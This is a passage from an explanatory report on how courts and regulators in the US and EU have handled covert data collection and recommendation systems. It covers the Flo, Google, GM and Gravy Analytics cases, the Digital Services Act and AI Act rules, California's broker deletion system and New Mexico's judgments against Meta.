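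Meta received only part of what the user typed into Flo. From the question about her last period, it learned only whether she knew the date. But Flo then calculated where she was in her cycle, and Meta's code sent Meta the result, with a label that could mark her as pregnant or past her fertile days. The code also sent her age and identifiers that could link the data to a Facebook profile, and it collected these even if she didn't have one.

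Flo had promised users that it would keep their health information confidential. A jury unanimously found that Meta had violated a California law by eavesdropping on or recording Flo users' communications without their consent. The judge upheld the verdict in September 2025.

MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds* reports that a Meta spokesperson called the claims false and said the company's terms forbid developers from sending it health data. Flo's developers chose which events to log, but Meta's terms did not themselves filter out health data, and its code accepted what the app sent.

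Google, Flo and the analytics company Flurry settled for a total of $59.5 million. A judge said he would approve the settlement, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. Meta could owe far more. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025) reports that the users' lawyers asked for $5,000 per person. For a million users, that would come to $5 billion. The court does not seem to have ruled on the amount yet.

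The case is also linked to recommendation systems, because the evidence when the judge allowed the class action included material on how Meta used the data for its advertising business and machine learning. The jury did not have to decide whether this use changed what any woman saw.

### Google's off switch

Google's account settings include a switch for saving activity from apps and websites that use its services. Some users turned it off, but Google kept collecting data from other companies' apps through code that the developers had included. It stored this data separately from users' accounts and called it anonymised. Google argued that users had consented, because it had told them they could control what was "saved in your Google Account". That wording did not mention that Google still collected data outside the account, so users would have had to infer it.

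In September 2025 a jury found Google liable for invading users' privacy. To reach that verdict, jurors had to conclude that users reasonably expected privacy and that Google's conduct was highly offensive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026). They awarded $425.7 million but no punitive damages, and cleared Google of breaking California's computer data access law.

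The users then asked the judge to stop the collection, make Google destroy the models it had built with the data, and take $2.36 billion of its profits. He denied all three requests in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Equitable Relief* (2026). He reasoned that collecting the data was not illegal in itself, and that Google had broken the law by misdescribing the collection. After the trial, Google added a statement that it can collect data not associated with an account "regardless of these settings", and the judge considered the problem fixed.

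The users won, but Google can still collect the data. Although the new sentence helps people who read it, most Australians in the OAIC's survey usually did not read such policies in full. A law that only punishes companies for misdescribing their tracking does little for people who object to the tracking itself.

Individual users also receive little of the money. The $425.7 million verdict against Google covers a class of about 98 million people, whose lawyers received $146.8 million, according to Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*. That leaves less than $3 per person, and Google is appealing the verdict (MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict*, 2026). In a separate $62 million settlement over location data, Google's users received nothing because the courts accepted that paying them all would be infeasible (Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy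 Deal With No Class Payouts*).

### Driving records and visits to clinics

According to the FTC's complaint, General Motors (GM) and its subsidiary OnStar collected drivers' precise locations from their cars, sometimes every three seconds, along with records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. They sold this data to firms that compile reports on consumers, and insurers used the reports to set prices or refuse cover. The FTC also alleged that the sign-up process was so confusing that some drivers did not know they had joined GM's Smart Driver programme, which the company presented as a way to improve their driving.

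In March 2024 the *New York Times* described a man in Seattle whose insurance costs had risen by 21%. His file at a consumer reporting firm listed 640 trips that he and his wife had made in six months. GM, which had shared the driving data, soon ended the programme. It settled with the FTC before any court had tested the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in January 2026. GM may not give driving data to consumer reporting firms for five years, and for 20 years it must get drivers' explicit consent before collecting or sharing most of it.

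The FTC's complaint against Gravy Analytics, the location broker that hackers later broke into, is closer to the worry about identity than the GM case, in which the data was used to set insurance prices rather than to recommend content. The FTC alleged that the company and its subsidiary Venntel handled more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices without properly checking that people had consented. Gravy Analytics bought much of its data from other suppliers. It drew virtual boundaries around places, listed the phones that had been inside them, and sold lists of people who had attended events connected with medical conditions or places of worship. Other lists sorted people by inferred political activity or religious outlook.

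The company settled, and the order became final in January 2025. It bars the sale of sensitive location data, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement, and requires the company to delete its historical data. A separate case against the broker Mobilewalla concerned data it had retained from advertising auctions.

### What platforms told the FTC

The FTC's 2024 report is based on orders the agency sent to nine social media and video companies in December 2020, under a power it can use without accusing a company of wrongdoing. FTC staff called the companies' limits on collecting and keeping data "woefully inadequate". Some companies responded to deletion requests by removing the details that identified the user and keeping the rest. Most treated teenagers' data the same as adults'.

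The companies' answers are good evidence of ordinary practice because they cover whole companies, and not only those that were caught. But the answers are six years old, and the report did not find that any company had broken the law.

### European rules on consent and recommendation

EU data protection law, by contrast, requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data at all, and a stronger one, usually explicit consent, for sensitive data such as health information. In 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled against Meta in its dispute with the German competition authority. It held that visiting a website can by itself reveal sensitive information, and that Meta could not easily justify personalised advertising without consent. Under that ruling, Meta would need Ana's explicit consent to use her visit to the page about incontinence, even if the health site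 had disclosed the tracking in its privacy policy.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not cover practices that already fall under data protection or consumer law, so a misleading cookie banner remains a matter for privacy authorities. Article 26 bans ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, and Article 28 bans ads based on profiling to people the platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors.

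Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to set out in their terms, in plain language, the main factors that determine what they recommend. Article 38 requires an option not based on profiling for each recommendation system, but it applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The AI Act, whose bans have applied since February 2025, contains the nearest thing to a law against covert manipulation. It prohibits an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

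- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

In Marek's case, hiding the inference that he is lonely might count as a deceptive technique. He would still have to show that he would not have installed the dating app anyway, which neither he nor the regulator can observe. He would also have to show significant harm, and the price of a few months' subscription hardly qualifies. A related ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A teenager would qualify by age, but loneliness after a separation probably does not count, and this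 ban also requires significant harm.

The ban could reach software that learned to exploit people without anyone planning it, because a system's effect is enough, although a company could argue that the word "purposefully" excludes such software. The harm threshold makes sense for a rule with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, since a broad ban could catch ordinary advertising. The ban therefore covers extreme cases and leaves everyday steering of users to other laws.

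The European Commission plans to fill part of that gap with a Digital Fairness Act. In 2024 it reviewed consumer law and found weaknesses in how the rules deal with deceptive design, addictive features and personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, which normally takes more than a year.

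### Enforcement so far

Privacy authorities have the longest enforcement record. In October 2024, Ireland's regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million for analysing users' behaviour and targeting advertisements without a valid legal basis. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under a separate law on the market power of large platforms for making Europeans choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying for a subscription.

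Regulators have acted on recommendation systems more recently. The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned its blue verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not the ranking of posts. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaks the Act, citing endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had not properly assessed the risk to users' wellbeing and had paid too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. It suggested disabling endless scrolling over time and changing the recommendation system. TikTok called the findings false. A preliminary finding does not establish a breach, and the company can reply to it. Later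 that month the Commission opened proceedings against the retailer Shein, partly over addictive design and how it explains its recommendations.

Private groups can also sue. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights organisation, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profile-based feed after they had chosen another. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to respect users' choice and treated the automatic return as a prohibited design. The ruling shows that a legal right to choose a feed may be of little use if the company can reset the choice. Meta said it would appeal.

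### What the public asked for and what it got

The final text of the Digital Services Act met only some of the demands made in the EU's consultation. The table lists the main demands Ruohonen identified, from most to least common.

| Request | What the Digital Services Act contains |
|---|---|
| More transparency | Main factors in the platform's terms, but no duty to explain why a particular person saw a particular post |
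| A choice over algorithmic recommendations | An option without profiling on the largest platforms, which can keep profiling as the default |
| Outside audits | Yearly independent audits of the largest platforms, and access to data for regulators and approved researchers |
| Education and explanations for ordinary people | Plain language in the terms, but nothing on education |
| A ban on recommendation systems | No general ban, but limits on profiling for advertisements |
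| Human supervision | Staff must help decide complaints about removed content, but need not supervise ranking |

Some respondents wanted a way to opt out, while others wanted a chronological or similar feed for everyone who had not opted in. The difference matters because the MIT and cookie experiments suggest that many people keep the default. The law adopted only the opt-out.

Some respondents wanted platforms to show people all the data inferred about them. Industry groups argued that existing data protection law was enough, because it let people object to automated decisions. Critics pointed out that this right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which a list of suggested videos rarely has.

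Ruohonen judges the Digital Services Act's rules on recommendation systems weak and counts only three: the explanations, the profiling-free option and the duty on the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks. This is a little harsh, because it omits the ban on manipulative design and the limits on profiling for advertisements. But the criticism of the explanations is fair. A user who learns that a platform considers "posts you interacted with" still doesn't know why they see dating advertisements at night.

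Businesses mostly objected that transparency would expose trade secrets or help people game the rankings. These objections don't apply to the request for a choice, since a company can offer a chronological feed without revealing how its other feed works. Ruohonen suggests, as a hypothesis for further research, that lobbying kept the rules narrow.

### California's deletion system

The public condemns selling data more than any other practice, and California has the most direct remedy. Since January 2026, its residents have been able to file a single request on a state website telling every registered data broker to delete their data. More than 500 brokers are registered. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days, delete the data and stop selling any they later acquire about those people. A broker that ignores a request risks a fine of $200 a day.

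California's system for deleting data held by brokers removes one obstacle to acting on privacy concerns, because people do not have to find out which brokers hold their data. It does not cover information from public records, such as voter rolls, or some data regulated by other laws. It also generally does not cover data that a company collected directly from its own users. For example, a Californian can use it to erase a broker's list of the clinics they have visited, but not a video app's own record of when they paused on videos late at night.

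### Proving that a feed changed someone

In the cases that succeeded, nobody had to prove that users were worse off in any way they could feel. California's eavesdropping law sets a fixed sum in damages per person. New Mexico's penalty depended on misleading statements, although Meta argued that the state had proved no harm, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*.

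Suits over covert tracking fail when users cannot show what the company took, and secrecy helps the company because only it has that evidence. Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit* reports that a judge dismissed one claim about Meta's pixel on the website of California's motor vehicle department because the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that another judge dismissed a suit accusing Google of secretly tracking private messages through its Gemini assistant because the plaintiffs gave too little detail about the data or any future harm. They may try again.

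People in Ana's position have done better. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that a judge has let Facebook users sue as a group over Meta's pixel on healthcare providers' websites. The decision settles only who can sue together, so Meta can still win the case.

A changed preference or self-image is much harder to bring to court. The FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Under its long-standing policy, emotional effects alone usually do not qualify as substantial injury. A plaintiff would also need to show what they would have been like without the feed, and experiments that report averages cannot establish that for one person. Someone who is content with the change would have no reason to sue, even if they never consented to it.

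The cases closest to a claim of identity manipulation are about children. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for violating consumer protection law, in a case separate from the one over Cambridge Analytica. According to Fortune (2026), the jurors agreed that Meta had hidden what it knew about dangers to children and had unfairly exploited their vulnerability and inexperience. But the jury was judging business practices and did not have to find that the feed had altered any child's tastes.

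After a three-week hearing, a judge then found that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal idea more familiar from pollution cases. New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) sets out the decision. The judge found that addictive algorithms were part of the nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, Source NM reports. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the payment to the cost of an environmental clean-up. The New Mexico Department of Justice says that court-supervised changes to Facebook and Instagram will last five years. Meta said it would appeal.

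Public nuisance law avoids part of the problem of proof because the state needs to show damage to the community, not to one identifiable child. It suits harms that a state can count, such as demand for mental health care, but a gradual change in how teenagers see themselves would leave no such record unless somebody had measured it. In August 2026 a federal judge also approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states over claims that the company hid social media's harms to young people (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

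The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to users' mental wellbeing. The Commission's case against TikTok rests partly on that duty, so it can succeed without evidence that the app changed a particular person. Regulators could use the same duty to make platforms test whether their feeds shift what people want or how they describe themselves. The Act lists harms to wellbeing, minors and fundamental rights among the risks to assess, but it does not mention identity.
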